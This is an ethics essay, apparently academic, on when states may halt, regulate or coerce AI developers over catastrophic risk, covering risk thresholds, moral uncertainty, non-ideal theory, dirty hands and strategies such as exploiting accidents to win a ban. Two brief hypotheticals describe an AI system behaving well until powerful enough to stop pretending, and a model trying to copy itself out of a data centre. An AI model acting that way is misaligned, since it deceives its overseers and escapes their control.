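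Limiting the risk to each person separately appeals to people who base the case for coercion on individual complaints, but it makes wronging somebody too easy when nobody knows who it will be. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a terrible war in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who is 10.1% likely to be an innocent civilian, or let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% for each person, he may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city. Under the same limit, a regulator could halt one of 100 blameless companies, drawn by lot, to frighten the other 99. Each company would face only a 1% risk, but the regulator would certainly wrong one of them.

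The method also fails if the government repeatedly imposes small risks on the same company. If each halt has an independent 5% chance of being undeserved, a company halted ten times has a 40% chance of being wronged at least once.

Tarsney judges each choice separately instead. Someone who could shoot the two skiers one at a time faces two choices, even if he carries out both with a single bullet. But if he can only shoot both with one bullet, he faces one choice, and Tarsney concedes that the limit then forbids shooting. For AI, this would mean that a government able to halt ten companies individually may halt them all, while a government that can only cut off the electricity to all ten together may not do so. It is hard to believe that the companies' rights depend on whether their electricity can be cut off separately.

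Tarsney thinks absolutists have to accept something at least as odd. If one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then surely 1,000 people may each do so on separate occasions, although it is almost certain that somebody innocent will die. Then one person may presumably take the same risk 1,000 times, or take all 1,000 risks at once by pressing a single button. If that is permissible, it is hard to deny that one may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, but rejecting any of them looks arbitrary.

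### Risk as a difference in kind

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that it is a mistake to multiply wrongs by probabilities at all. He holds that moral rules apply to kinds of acts, such as killing someone, endangering someone or imposing a trivial risk. A higher probability matters when it turns one kind of act into another, but no fixed percentage separates the kinds. Tenenbaum says he is such a terrible shot that driving someone may be more likely to kill them than firing a few bullets at them from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering them.

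Tenenbaum treats repeated risks in the same way. Suppose a man sometimes takes his dog to an office where one colleague, he doesn't know which, has a severe allergy. The colleague will fall ill only if the lift breaks down while they are both in it with the dog. This is so unlikely that an occasional ride seems fine. Then the man becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day. Each ride is as safe as before, but he is now endangering his colleague. Tenenbaum accepts that every ride might be permissible while the whole series is not, because the series is a different act.

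If Tenenbaum is right, it's consistent to approve of halting one company while rejecting an agency that halts companies whenever it becomes suspicious. Many people who worry about enforcement would take this position. But his view gives an official little help with borderline cases. To decide whether ten halts are ten acts or one policy, she would have to look closely at what each is for. It is also unclear whether a 1% risk of extinction counts as endangering people. Tenenbaum suspects that taking a child white-water rafting does not count, partly because the fun is inseparable from the danger, and an AI developer could make a similar argument about new medicines and powerful models.

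If each halt does equal good, the weighing rule gives the same result for one company as for all ten. The moral weight against one halt is 0.05 × *W* and against ten is 0.5 × *W*, and the benefit also grows tenfold. *In dubious battle*, by Seth Lazar, who works on the ethics of war, also rejects fixed levels of probability for decisions about killing. It considers a standard like the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt" but favors fitting constraints into decision theory. One drawback is that enough good can then outweigh any constraint, though threshold deontologists already accept this. A more serious problem arises when the probabilities are very small.

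### Tiny chances of vast harms

Suppose a stranger tells a regulator that the laptop in a certain bakery is about to wipe out humanity, along with 10¹⁸ future people. The regulator thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) that this is true. Seizing the laptop would save 1,000 lives on average. The baker's right to her laptop is worth much less than 1,000 lives, so under the weighing rule, the regulator should seize it. If the regulator doubts the story even more, the stranger can claim that more people are at stake. Philosophers call this sort of case Pascal's mugging. Most think something has gone wrong, but they disagree about what.

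Ignoring any probability below some level would deal with the laptop case, but the level is again arbitrary, and the result depends on how one describes the danger. An AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone might do so in any of 10,000 ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Somebody who ignored one-in-a-million dangers could ignore all of them one by one. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) examines this difficulty among several others. Small risks also add up, as Häggström warned about limits applied to one model at a time.

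Another proposal caps the value of good outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. It is then always wrong to do something certain to kill an innocent person, but one may take up to a 10% risk of killing someone innocent if enough lives are at stake. With the cap, an absolutist gets something like a fixed limit on risk without having to choose it separately.

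These numbers make the halt in the example run much harder to justify. It has a 0.5% chance of saving everyone, which is worth at most 0.5 points, and a 99% chance of wronging the company. It is therefore permissible only if wronging the company counts for less than about half a point, or about one 2,000th as much as killing an innocent person. This seems plausible for a year's halt with compensation, but much less so for imprisoning the engineers.

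A limit on how much saving more lives can matter is hard to defend, because saving a third person does not seem to matter less when somebody has already saved two others. There is also a good argument for taking long shots seriously. Imagine a million patients and two treatments. One is certain to save a single patient, chosen at random. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all of them, and would also give them slightly longer lives. Each patient has the same chance of survival either way, so every patient has a reason to prefer the second treatment. A doctor who refuses long shots on principle would be acting against the interests of every patient. But people who accept long shots without any limit can end up preferring a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes, and paying to avoid information.

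Nobody has a fully satisfactory solution, but the dispute probably matters less for AI than it first appears. On the slow-progress estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, halting one large training run would have about a 1 in 125,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks than that on a single journey. A rule that ignored chances of one in a quadrillion would protect the baker but barely change the argument about AI.

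### When to wait for evidence

An official who does not know whether a model is deadly could try to find out before acting. Tenenbaum thinks that many moral rules require this. If you invite someone to dinner and suspect that she is vegetarian, you should ask her before you cook, and keep asking until you know. He mentions a meat lover who avoids telephoning his guests for fear of learning that they are vegetarian. A developer that avoids testing its models for dangerous abilities behaves in much the same way. Forcing it to disclose its results may be the easiest way for a government to learn more.

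Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change what one does. Suppose a test detects 90% of deadly models and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. Of 100,000 models like the one in the example run, 1,000 are deadly and the test catches 900 of them. It also raises the alarm for 4,950 of the 99,000 safe ones. So a model that sets off the alarm is deadly with probability

900 / (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%,

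and one that passes is deadly with a probability of about 0.1%. Someone who weighs risks will find this very useful, because one result makes the danger about 150 times as likely as the other. But an official who may halt only companies that are 95% likely to be dangerous would learn nothing that mattered. She could not order a halt before the test, and she could not order one after an alarm either. To satisfy her with a single alarm, the test would have to misfire on fewer than one safe model in 2,000.

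Waiting is also risky if the harm might come first. Suppose a perfect test takes three months, and a deadly model has a 10% chance of escaping control in that time unless the government halts the run. Letting the run continue would then kill 0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 8 million, people on average. Halting it for three months would cost the company about $2.5 billion and delay the medicines. About 15.5 million people die in three months, so the temporary halt is better unless the AI would have prevented more than half of those deaths. If the chance of escape is only 0.1%, continuing would kill 80,000 people on average, and the halt is worse if the medicines would have prevented even 1% of deaths.

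The advice to wait for evidence can sometimes support stopping a developer's training run. Because extinction is irreversible and a government can lift a halt after three months, it may make sense to stop the run first and gather the evidence afterwards. But the deaths of patients during those three months are also irreversible, so one cannot simply choose whichever option looks easier to reverse. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most once the system exists, it would be better to use the three months then, provided they can contain the system.

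### When the doubt is about morality

Testing a model cannot show whether the company had a right to train it. An official might be 60% confident that exposing people to a 1% risk of death is enough to make a company liable. The chance that halting the example run wrongs the company is then 0.4 × 0.99, or about 40%, instead of the 99% on McMahan's account alone. A rule requiring 95% confidence that the halt does not wrong the company would still forbid it, but Tarsney's 50% limit no longer would.

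Some philosophers think an official's moral doubts make no difference to what she ought to do. They think that depends on the facts, or her evidence about them, and on the true moral principles, whether or not she believes them. Brian Weatherson argues that a good person cares about people's welfare and rights, and that caring about doing "the right thing", whatever it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. Elizabeth Harman adds that not knowing what morality requires is no excuse for acting wrongly. Both points have some force, since we do not forgive a slave owner because he sincerely thought slavery was fine. But an official facing a deadline cannot first settle which moral principles are true, and it seems reckless for her to ignore a serious possibility that she is about to do something terrible.

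The simplest way to take moral doubt into account, called "my favourite theory", is to act on the moral theory one finds most probable and ignore the rest. The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given theory. One multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by one's confidence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total.

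Suppose an official has 70% confidence in a view on which halting the example run violates the company's rights, and this view scores the halt at −10. She has 30% confidence in a view on which the stakes override those rights, and it scores the halt at +100. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of the halt is

0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 100 = −7 + 30 = +23,

so she should order it. Her favourite theory forbids it. In fact, on these scores the halt comes out ahead as long as she has more than about 9% confidence in the view that supports it.

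Following one's favourite theory avoids having to compare scores. But this rule treats a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong as worse than a 49% chance of committing an atrocity. Its recommendation also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the official notices that her 70% consists of 25% in a libertarian view, 25% in a Kantian one and 20% in a view about the rule of law. The view that supports the halt, at 30%, is now her favourite, although she has not changed her mind about anything. Johan Gustafsson defended the rule in 2014 and gave it up in 2022, partly because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than another available series, according to every theory one takes seriously.

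Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the trouble with counting theories, since the three views against the halt still add up to 70%, but it ignores how much is at stake. A parliament that decides by simple majority has the same defect, because 70 members who mildly oppose a halt will outvote 30 who think it is the most important decision of their lives.

### Comparing one theory's scores with another's

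The +23 depends on treating the two theories' scores as being in the same units. If a point on the second view is worth only a tenth of a point on the first, the +100 becomes +10 and the total is −4, so the official should not order the halt. Neither theory includes a rate for converting its scores into the other's. A Kantian who thinks the halt is wrong might even deny that wrongness comes in amounts.

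One approach is to find something both theories value and use it as a common unit. This may work reasonably well for AI, because almost everybody agrees that a death is bad, and someone who believes in rights can often say roughly how many lives saved would justify infringing a right. It does not work for a theory on which no number of lives would be enough.

Another approach adjusts each theory's scores so that all theories have equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst available options the same for every theory. In this example, the halt would score −1 on one view and +1 on the other, for a total of −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4. With only two theories and two options, the more probable theory then always determines the choice, as if the official had followed her favourite one. The calculation ignores the size of the stakes, even though people looked beyond favourite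 theories in order to take stakes into account. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead equalise how much a theory's scores vary across all possible options. A particular choice can then still be unusually important on one theory, but there is no agreed way to decide how much each of the infinitely many possible options should count.

If the official uses each theory's own scores, a theory with extreme scores can decide the result even when the official has little confidence in it. Suppose the official has 1% confidence in a theory that counts all future people and scores the halt at +1 million. That theory contributes 10,000 points, which outweighs everything else. Someone with 1% confidence in an equally extreme theory of property could get the opposite answer. Pruss (2022) describes a similar problem for constraints in *another thought on consequentializing*. Suppose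 breaching a constraint would be wrong even to save a million lives, so that a breach counts for more than a million deaths. You can save 10,000 people, but you think there is a 1% chance that doing so breaches the constraint. The weighing rule then requires you to let them die, although you are 99% confident that saving them is not wrong.

Ignoring improbable theories or limiting how much any one theory can count would help, but would have the same drawbacks as before. One per cent is also a high probability to ignore in a debate about a 1% chance of extinction.

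Until philosophers settle this, an official can check whether her decision depends on the exchange rate. Suppose she could order a shorter halt with full compensation, which scores −2 on the view that protects the company's rights and +60 on the view that puts the stakes first. At the original exchange rate, the shorter halt totals +16.6, somewhat worse than the full halt's +23. But if points on the second view are worth a tenth as much, the shorter halt totals +0.4 and the full halt −4. Like Jill, who prescribed the drug that was certain not to be the best, the official may have good reason to choose an option that is not ideal under either theory.

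## Policies that could be achieved but would be wrong

The plan most likely to help a government stop the example run may be morally impermissible. Suppose officials learn of a fault in the AI system that runs a city's traffic lights. If they keep quiet, people will die in crashes, and frightened voters may then support a ban on dangerous training runs. Most people would think it wrong to keep quiet, even though the plan might succeed and needs no new law or foreign government's agreement.

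Philosophers can describe such cases using the distinction John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory concerns the principles that would govern a perfectly just society, assuming that nearly everyone follows them and that the society is not too poor or troubled to do so. Non-ideal theory concerns what to do when people or circumstances fall short.

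A. John Simmons worked out what this means for policy in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), which Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, calls one of the most developed interpretations of Rawls's distinction. Simmons defends the assumption that everyone complies, although it looks unrealistic. If a town is comparing two traffic codes and drivers ignore one of them, the number of crashes will reflect the drivers' behaviour more than the quality of the code. We can likewise ask which rules for AI would be best if every developer obeyed them. Under those rules, developers would probably test their models, report the results honestly and stop when the results were bad, and nobody would need the power to seize a data centre.

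Societies fall short of the ideal partly through bad luck, such as poverty or inherited customs, and partly because some people know what justice requires and refuse to do it. Hendrix counts honest ignorance as bad luck. He also thinks the two causes usually work together, because people often block a reform when they sincerely believe they may pursue their own interests by any legal means. This is probably true of many AI companies. Publishing test results may be enough to persuade an honestly mistaken developer, but one that understands the danger and carries on is more likely to need the threat of a penalty.

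### The moral test comes first

On Simmons's reading of Rawls, a non-ideal policy must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. A policy that is morally impermissible cannot make up for that by doing very well on the other two requirements.

Suppose a government has two plans for stopping the example run. It could negotiate with the company, which has a 30% chance of working, or fabricate evidence of fraud against the company's directors, which has a 90% chance. On Simmons's view, the government must reject the fabrication before considering how well it would work, even though someone who added up scores for each plan's decency and effectiveness might choose it. If the negotiations fail, the government has to look for another permissible plan, and if there isn't one, it has to let the run continue.

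Consequences can still affect whether a policy is permissible. Anyone who accepts threshold deontology or a lesser-evil justification will count the lives at stake when applying the moral test. Hendrix notes that neither Rawls nor Simmons says very precisely what the test requires, beyond not infringing anyone's legitimate moral interests too deeply. So two people could accept Simmons's three tests and still disagree about whether the government may frame the directors to save 40 million lives on average.

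A policy can be wrong even if nothing else will work, though arguments about AI often mistakenly assume otherwise. Such a policy meets the moral test's requirement of necessity, but it may still be disproportionate or violate a right that the stakes are not high enough to override.

The tests also call for different kinds of knowledge. Simmons leaves permissibility to moral and political philosophy, but thinks economists, psychologists and political scientists are better placed to judge what is possible and effective. An AI researcher who says that only drastic measures can prevent a catastrophe is giving evidence about effectiveness. She may be the best person to give it, but her expertise doesn't make her an authority on whom the government may harm.

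### Steps on a longer path

When several policies pass the tests, Rawls and Simmons give priority to the more grievous injustices. Exposing 8 billion people to a 1% chance of death looks far more grievous than halting a company without a proper hearing, so a government that could correct only one of these should correct the exposure to risk.

Simmons thinks governments should judge each policy as part of a strategy for eventually removing all injustice, rather than simply do whatever removes the worst injustice today. They may have to choose the morally worse of two policies if the better one would permanently block progress toward that goal. The worse policy must still be morally permissible, because every step in the strategy must be.

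The example run shows how much this can matter. Halting it removes half a percentage point of risk. Suppose that nine similar runs will follow over the next decade, and that a treaty would halve the risk from each. Ignoring small overlaps, the treaty would remove 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 percentage points. Now suppose that a government which has already stopped its own company has less to offer in negotiations, so that the halt lowers the chance of a treaty from 40% to 20%. This costs

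0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9 percentage points,

which is more than the halt gains. Judged on its own, the halt is a good policy, but as a step on this path it does more harm than good. The two effects would cancel out if the halt lowered the chance of a treaty by about 11 points. The halt might also make a treaty more likely by showing other countries that the government is serious, in which case judging it alone would understate its value.

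Karl Popper warned that if people plan towards a distant ideal they are likely to revise along the way, the steps they have already taken may turn out to lead in the wrong direction. This is a serious worry about AI, where researchers' ideas of what is dangerous can change within a year or two. It is less serious for the calculation above, which covers only the next ten years and does not require knowing what a perfectly just world with AI would be like. Hendrix reaches a similar compromise, accepting that improving a society requires at least an implicit idea of a just one, but suggesting that people may do best to start with the injustices they already know how to reduce.

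Amartya Sen goes further and thinks governments can do without the ideal. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he points out that people don't need a theory of the perfectly just society to see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just. Similarly, they can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Officials could agree that testing AI models is better than not testing them, even if they disagree completely about who should control superintelligence.

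Simmons also uses a mountain analogy, in which a climber who always steps upwards may end up on top of a foothill and have to go back down to reach the summit. Sen seems right that people can compare two policies without knowing the ideal, but Simmons also seems right that the policy that is better today can make the ideal harder to reach.

Their approaches differ more sharply over wrongdoing. When Sen compares outcomes, he includes how each came about, so he can say that a ban won by deceiving voters is worse than the same ban won honestly. But he might still rank the dishonest ban above no ban. Unless he gave some wrongs overriding importance, he would weigh the deception against the ban's benefits, whereas on Simmons's view the deception could rule the ban out.

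### When moral costs count as obstacles

Simmons distinguishes whether a policy is possible from whether it is right. The philosopher Juha Räikkä, however, argued in 1998 that moral objections to changing from one arrangement to another affect whether the new arrangement is feasible. On this view, a worldwide ban on large training runs would not be feasible if a government could enforce it only by bombing data centres, even if the bombing would work.

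This has the advantage of making people who propose an attractive end state consider the costs of getting there. But Southwood, who classes Räikkä's view as a cost-based account of feasibility in *The feasibility issue*, objects that whether an option is costly and whether it is infeasible are different questions. People normally stop considering an option once they learn that it is infeasible, but they may have to keep considering a terribly costly one because the alternatives are worse. A climber with a trapped arm would be wrong to call amputation infeasible, since it might be the only way to survive.

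It also seems better for public debate to separate whether a policy is achievable from whether it is right. A minister who says that a halt is "not feasible" may mean that the company would ignore it, or that she thinks it would be unfair to shareholders. Engineers and lawyers can check whether the company could ignore a halt. The public is entitled to dispute the claim about fairness, but is less likely to do so if the minister presents it as a technical fact.

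Ministers also call a policy infeasible when they merely don't want to adopt it. This is a mistake on another account that Southwood discusses, which he and Geoffrey Brennan proposed in 2007. They held that something is feasible for an agent that would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. Australia could invade Tuvalu, though it almost certainly won't. Similarly, a government may be able to halt an AI company easily but be quite unlikely to do so.

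A treaty is harder to judge by this standard, because no single agent can try to bring it about. Southwood notes that each member of a group may be able to do its part even though the group cannot act together. The United States and China might each be able to stop large training runs yet be unable to do so together, perhaps because neither will go first.

Some of these disagreements arise because philosophers use the same words differently. *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of “Ideal Theory” and “Non-Ideal Theory”* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2023) proposes that political philosophers mostly stop using the terms "ideal theory" and "non-ideal theory". It cites a survey by Laura Valentini that found three meanings. A theory may be ideal because it assumes that everyone complies, because it ignores what is realistic, or because it describes a final goal instead of the steps towards it. Other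 philosophers draw the distinction in still other ways.

A permanent ban on superintelligence with international inspectors could be called either ideal or non-ideal. It is non-ideal in that it is designed for a world in which some people cheat. It may be ideal in that no government is close to accepting it, and also if its supporters want it as the final arrangement. Calling the ban "non-ideal" would therefore tell a listener almost nothing. McPherson and Plunkett sensibly recommend saying directly which simplifying assumption someone is making and whether it is a good one. Simmons's tests can still be used, because one can ask whether a policy is permissible, possible and effective without using either label.

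### Dirty hands

Simmons's moral test assumes that a policy is either permissible or not, and that a government may never adopt one that is not. But Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, thinks that an official can sometimes do what she ought to do, all things considered, and still be guilty of a wrong. He calls this problem "dirty hands", after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that he later used the idea in his account of supreme emergency.

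In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In another, a leader who has campaigned against torture takes office during a colonial war. He orders his officers to torture a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order, but that he commits a moral crime by giving it.

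A natural objection is that this is a contradiction, since an act cannot be wrong if one ought to do it. A utilitarian might say that the leader made a hard choice correctly and has nothing to feel guilty about, but that such guilt is useful because it makes politicians break moral rules less often. Walzer replies that this explanation defeats itself, because a leader who came to believe that his guilt was merely useful would probably stop feeling it.

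Walzer distinguishes guilt from the discomfort of doing something unpleasant. Armies sometimes give a few members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. The blanks can rightly comfort a soldier who thinks the execution is just. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway for some overriding political reason, he knows he has done wrong. If the blanks make him feel better, he cannot have taken his belief very seriously.

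An ordinary halt does not seem to dirty anyone's hands in this sense. If a government justifiably stops a blameless company for a year, it seems to owe the company a debt afterwards. Walzer mentions a similar suggestion Nozick made in 1968, that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. Money is a reasonable way to repair a financial loss. The idea of dirty hands fits better if officials knowingly imprison innocent engineers, or if patients with a real claim against the government die because a halt delayed their medicines.

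Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Walzer notes that politicians often commit wrongs that they only think are necessary. He discusses a view, suggested by the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that the official is guilty if the hoped-for result never comes and innocent if it does. An official who halted the example run might never learn whether doing so had saved anyone, so on this view she might never know whether she was guilty. Walzer rejects the view because "history has no powers of absolution" and because good results may have many causes.

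The idea of dirty hands is easy to abuse. A politician could order something terrible, announce how much it pained him and expect the public to admire his courage. Walzer sees this danger in Max Weber's picture of the tragic political hero, who decides how much he must suffer. Walzer prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which terrorists who have killed for a good cause accept their own execution. He does not demand anything so extreme, but he wants officials to accept a penalty that they do not set, and admits that nobody is in a position to impose it.

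A legislature could partly fill this gap for AI by, for example, requiring any official who knowingly overrides a blameless person's rights in an emergency to explain the decision in public and then leave office. This would discourage officials from treating inconveniences as emergencies, though it would not settle whether the decision was right.

### When rivals keep racing

Some policies would be unjust if everyone behaved well but seem permissible because some people do not. Sending inspectors into data centres would be a needless intrusion if every developer stopped when asked, but it may be the mildest measure that works once some developers cheat. The moral rule against needless intrusion still holds in that case, but inspections no longer break it because they are needed.

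In *Against Utopianism*, Enoch (2018) explains how one party's misconduct can affect another party's duties. If you ought to do something, saying "I'm not going to" doesn't excuse you. For example, a professor who always puts off reviewing papers still ought to accept the next one and review it on time. But if his assistant answers his letters and knows that he won't do the review, the assistant ought to decline the request.

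Enoch argues that, in deciding how to treat someone, one should regard the expected behaviour of third parties as part of the circumstances, like the weather. A bystander who swims moderately well may not have to rescue a drowning child if the lifeguard is about to jump in, but he does have to if she is going to stay in her chair. His duty to the child is the same whether the lifeguard is shirking hers or has a good excuse.

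A government deciding what to do about its own developers can reason the same way about a rival country that keeps racing. It has to consider what the rival will do and how that affects the danger, but the rival's wickedness does not entitle the government to take more risks with its own citizens' lives. The rival's behaviour could still make racing permissible. In Carlsmith's example, racing lowers a country's risk only if its rival is racing too.

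If both countries reason like this, each can use the other as its excuse. Unlike the weather, a rival may be racing only in response. Enoch allows that some duties depend on other people doing their part, and that one person's refusal may cause others to refuse too. He also accepts that treating misconduct as a given can encourage more of it. So before a government takes the rival's racing as fixed, it should find out whether the rival would stop if the government credibly promised to stop too.

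The political philosopher Liam Murphy has a different worry, that it is unfair to make people do more because others do less. He argues that when people share a duty to help the needy, each has to give only what they would owe if everyone gave their share. By the same logic, a careful developer might object to paying for inspections that only its reckless competitors have made necessary. Enoch answers that this addresses only the relationship between those who share the duty, and that to someone in desperate need, it hardly matters why the others failed to help. Murphy in any case restricts his principle to duties of beneficence, which do not include a developer's duty not to endanger people. The careful developer still has a fair complaint, but mainly against its competitors, and the government could address it by charging them for the inspections.

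Enoch limits his claim to third parties. He leaves open whether the wrongness of an attack affects what one may do to the attacker in self-defence. A rival's misconduct may therefore matter more when a government decides how to treat the rival than when it decides how to treat its own companies.

### Four options compared

Simmons's tests give quite different results for four things that a government might do about dangerous training runs.

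| Option | Morally permissible? | Politically possible? | Likely to succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified treaty | Yes, if there are limits on monitoring | Uncertain, because rivals have to agree | Fairly likely while training needs large data centres |
| A halt by one state | Probably, if it is temporary and the state pays any compensation it owes | Yes, for a state with power over the developer | Only if rivals do not fill the gap |
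| Letting an accident happen to win support for a ban | No | Yes, because a few officials need only keep quiet | Doubtful |
| Sabotage of a rival | Seriously disputed | Yes, for a state with the means | It may cause a delay but could end any negotiations |

Of these policies, the treaty is the most defensible morally but the least achievable politically. That is a reason to look for permissible steps that would make a treaty more likely, rather than to replace it with something easier but wrong. One such step is developing ways for countries to check each other's data centres without learning commercial secrets.

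A government can order a halt within its own borders tomorrow, but the halt may achieve little. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a ban in Europe might have no effect on the rules in the United States or China. Countries that kept developing AI could expect much faster economic growth, which would give every other country a strong reason to abandon the ban.

Suppose that halting the example run could provoke a rival into an equally dangerous run that it would not otherwise have attempted. The rival's run would add one percentage point of risk, while the halt removes half a point. The halt therefore makes the world safer only if the chance of provoking such a run is below 50%.

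Sabotage may also fail as a step towards a longer-term solution, because a country that has just lost a data centre to a cyberattack is unlikely to sign a treaty with the attacker or let in its inspectors. Whether sabotage is ever permissible depends on the separate question of when one state may use force against another.

### Using accidents to win a ban

The most contested of the four options is using accidents to win a ban on research into dangerous systems. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and his co-authors, argued that efforts to prevent AI accidents might backfire. If small accidents frighten the public into supporting a ban, preventing them could make a final catastrophe more likely. The paper suggested that it might be better to use an accident, or a near miss, to win the ban.

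Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, take such a policy to be allowing accidents to happen in order to rally support for a ban. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the plan would work. After a small accident, companies would say they had found and fixed the fault, while after a very large one it might be too late for a ban. There may also be no useful accident at all, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

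Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. In a loose sense, everyone who does less than everything possible to prevent accidents allows them. In the stricter sense, someone allows an accident if others would ordinarily expect her to help and she knows she could have prevented it. They propose putting more effort into using accidents that do occur to bring about effective policy, even if that makes accidents somewhat more likely.

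This reply works better for some people than for others. A campaigner who calls for a ban the day after a fatal accident has done nothing wrong. A charity may move its money from accident prevention to lobbying, since it never had a duty to prevent every accident. But the officials who know about the faulty traffic lights are allowing the deaths even in the strict sense, and so is a safety engineer who decides not to report a fault because she hopes the consequences will make people take the danger seriously.

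The officials could try to defend their silence by comparing the lives it saves with the deaths it allows. Suppose that 1,000 people will die in the crashes, and that the crashes will raise the chance of halting the example run by one percentage point. A halt saves 40 million lives on average, so the officials' silence saves 400,000 on average. If justifying each death requires saving more than 1,000 lives, their silence would have to save more than a million, so it is wrong. But if the crashes raised the chance of a halt by three points, silence would save 1.2 million lives on average, and the same rule would permit it.

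Nobody can predict the effect of an accident on public opinion that precisely, and officials who want a ban will be tempted to choose the higher figure. They also have an honest alternative, which is to repair the lights and tell the public how close the city came to disaster. A near miss may persuade fewer people than 1,000 deaths would, but the option of publicizing one makes it hard to argue that the deaths were necessary.

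Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unrest over automation instead. They argue that if AI replaces workers quickly, unions around the world could demand a ban on advanced AI research, and that job losses are harder than an accident to dismiss as a technical fault. The losses would have to be sudden, because when jobs disappear gradually, workers who lose them tend to blame themselves for not learning new skills. People who want a ban might therefore have to support faster automation for a time and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

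They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could lead to authoritarian government or war. In its defence, they argue that people generally consider automation permissible even though it harms workers, because it makes almost everyone richer in the long run. But a factory owner who buys a robot wants cheaper goods, and would be just as happy if the workers he dismissed found better jobs the next day. The proposed strategy works only if they suffer enough to protest. Deliberately keeping people miserable so that they will be politically useful is much harder to justify than ordinary automation, and in this respect the strategy resembles letting the accident happen.

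Cappelen and colleagues mostly question whether unrest over faster automation would lead to a permanent ban on AI. They know of no good historical example of this, and the Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. A minor exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, partly because of a law inspired by worries about automation. Angry workers in the United States would also have little influence on policy in China. And the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI is to remove, so faster automation could make a ban less likely.

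Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that a group that has openly pushed for faster automation cannot credibly lead the workers who lose their jobs to it. Some activists would have to speed up automation while others organised the protests, and the plan might collapse if the public learned that they were working together. Kant thought that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while it stays secret. A police raid on a kidnapper's house also depends on secrecy and is not wrong, but the police can announce in advance that they carry out such raids and explain why. The activists could not announce even their general policy to the workers whose anger they needed.

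## Who may use force: states, rival states and private persons

The police may break down a suspected kidnapper's door and hold him until a court can hear the case. A neighbour who locked him in her cellar on the same evidence would commit a crime, even if she treated him just as well. So an argument that somebody ought to stop the example run does not establish who may stop it.

John Locke argued in 1689 that people without a government could each punish wrongdoers, but would do it badly because they would be judging their own cases. They would go easy on their friends and take revenge on others. Kant added that even well-meaning people disagree about what their rights are, and none of them has special standing to impose an opinion on the rest. Kant's point fits the dispute over AI quite well. A safety researcher and an engineer at an AI company may both be sincere and well informed, yet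 disagree about whether a 1% risk entitles anyone to switch off the machines.

Huemer denies that governments have any special moral standing. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines a villager who catches vandals, locks them in his basement and then demands that his neighbours pay for the service. People would be outraged, although governments do much the same. Huemer concludes that a government may use force only where a private person may. Someone who agrees with him can still prefer that a state stop AI developers, because a decent state has ways of finding and correcting its mistakes that the villager lacks.

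### What a state can add

A state can publish its rules before it uses force. If the law says that nobody may train a model above a certain size without passing a test, a company can read the law, take the test and avoid any penalty. The neighbour has told nobody her rule, so the kidnapper's innocent lodger can only guess how to avoid being held in her cellar.

An independent court can also check the evidence. Officials who have decided that a company is dangerous will tend to interpret new information as support for that view, and a judge who had no part in the decision has less reason to. A judge might, however, lift a halt that was justified. Keeping the halt in force during a quick appeal reduces that risk, but the company has to stay halted for longer.

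If the halt was a mistake, voters can remove the officials who ordered it, and the company can claim compensation from the treasury. Voters could not remove a neighbour who forced the halt herself, and she could not pay $10 billion in compensation.

Unlike a private defender, a state has to treat like cases alike. A woman who can fight off only one of two attackers may choose either. But if two companies are training equally dangerous models and the government halts only the one whose founder gave money to the opposition, that company has a fair complaint, even though its training run was dangerous. If the government has enough inspectors for only one company, it should choose by a criterion it could defend in public, such as the size of the model, or draw lots.

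Being a government does not guarantee any of this. A ministry that halts companies in secret, hears no appeals and exempts the companies it favours has little more authority over those it halts than the neighbour would.

### Emergencies without a statute

Suppose evaluators tell a president on Friday that an AI model is trying to copy itself out of a company's data centre and may succeed by Monday, but the legislature has never given him the power to stop it.

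Locke thought that a ruler could sometimes act for the public good without the law's permission, and even against the law, for example by pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. That seems right in the case of the fire, but letting a ruler ignore the law whenever he sees an emergency gives him a reason to exaggerate threats.

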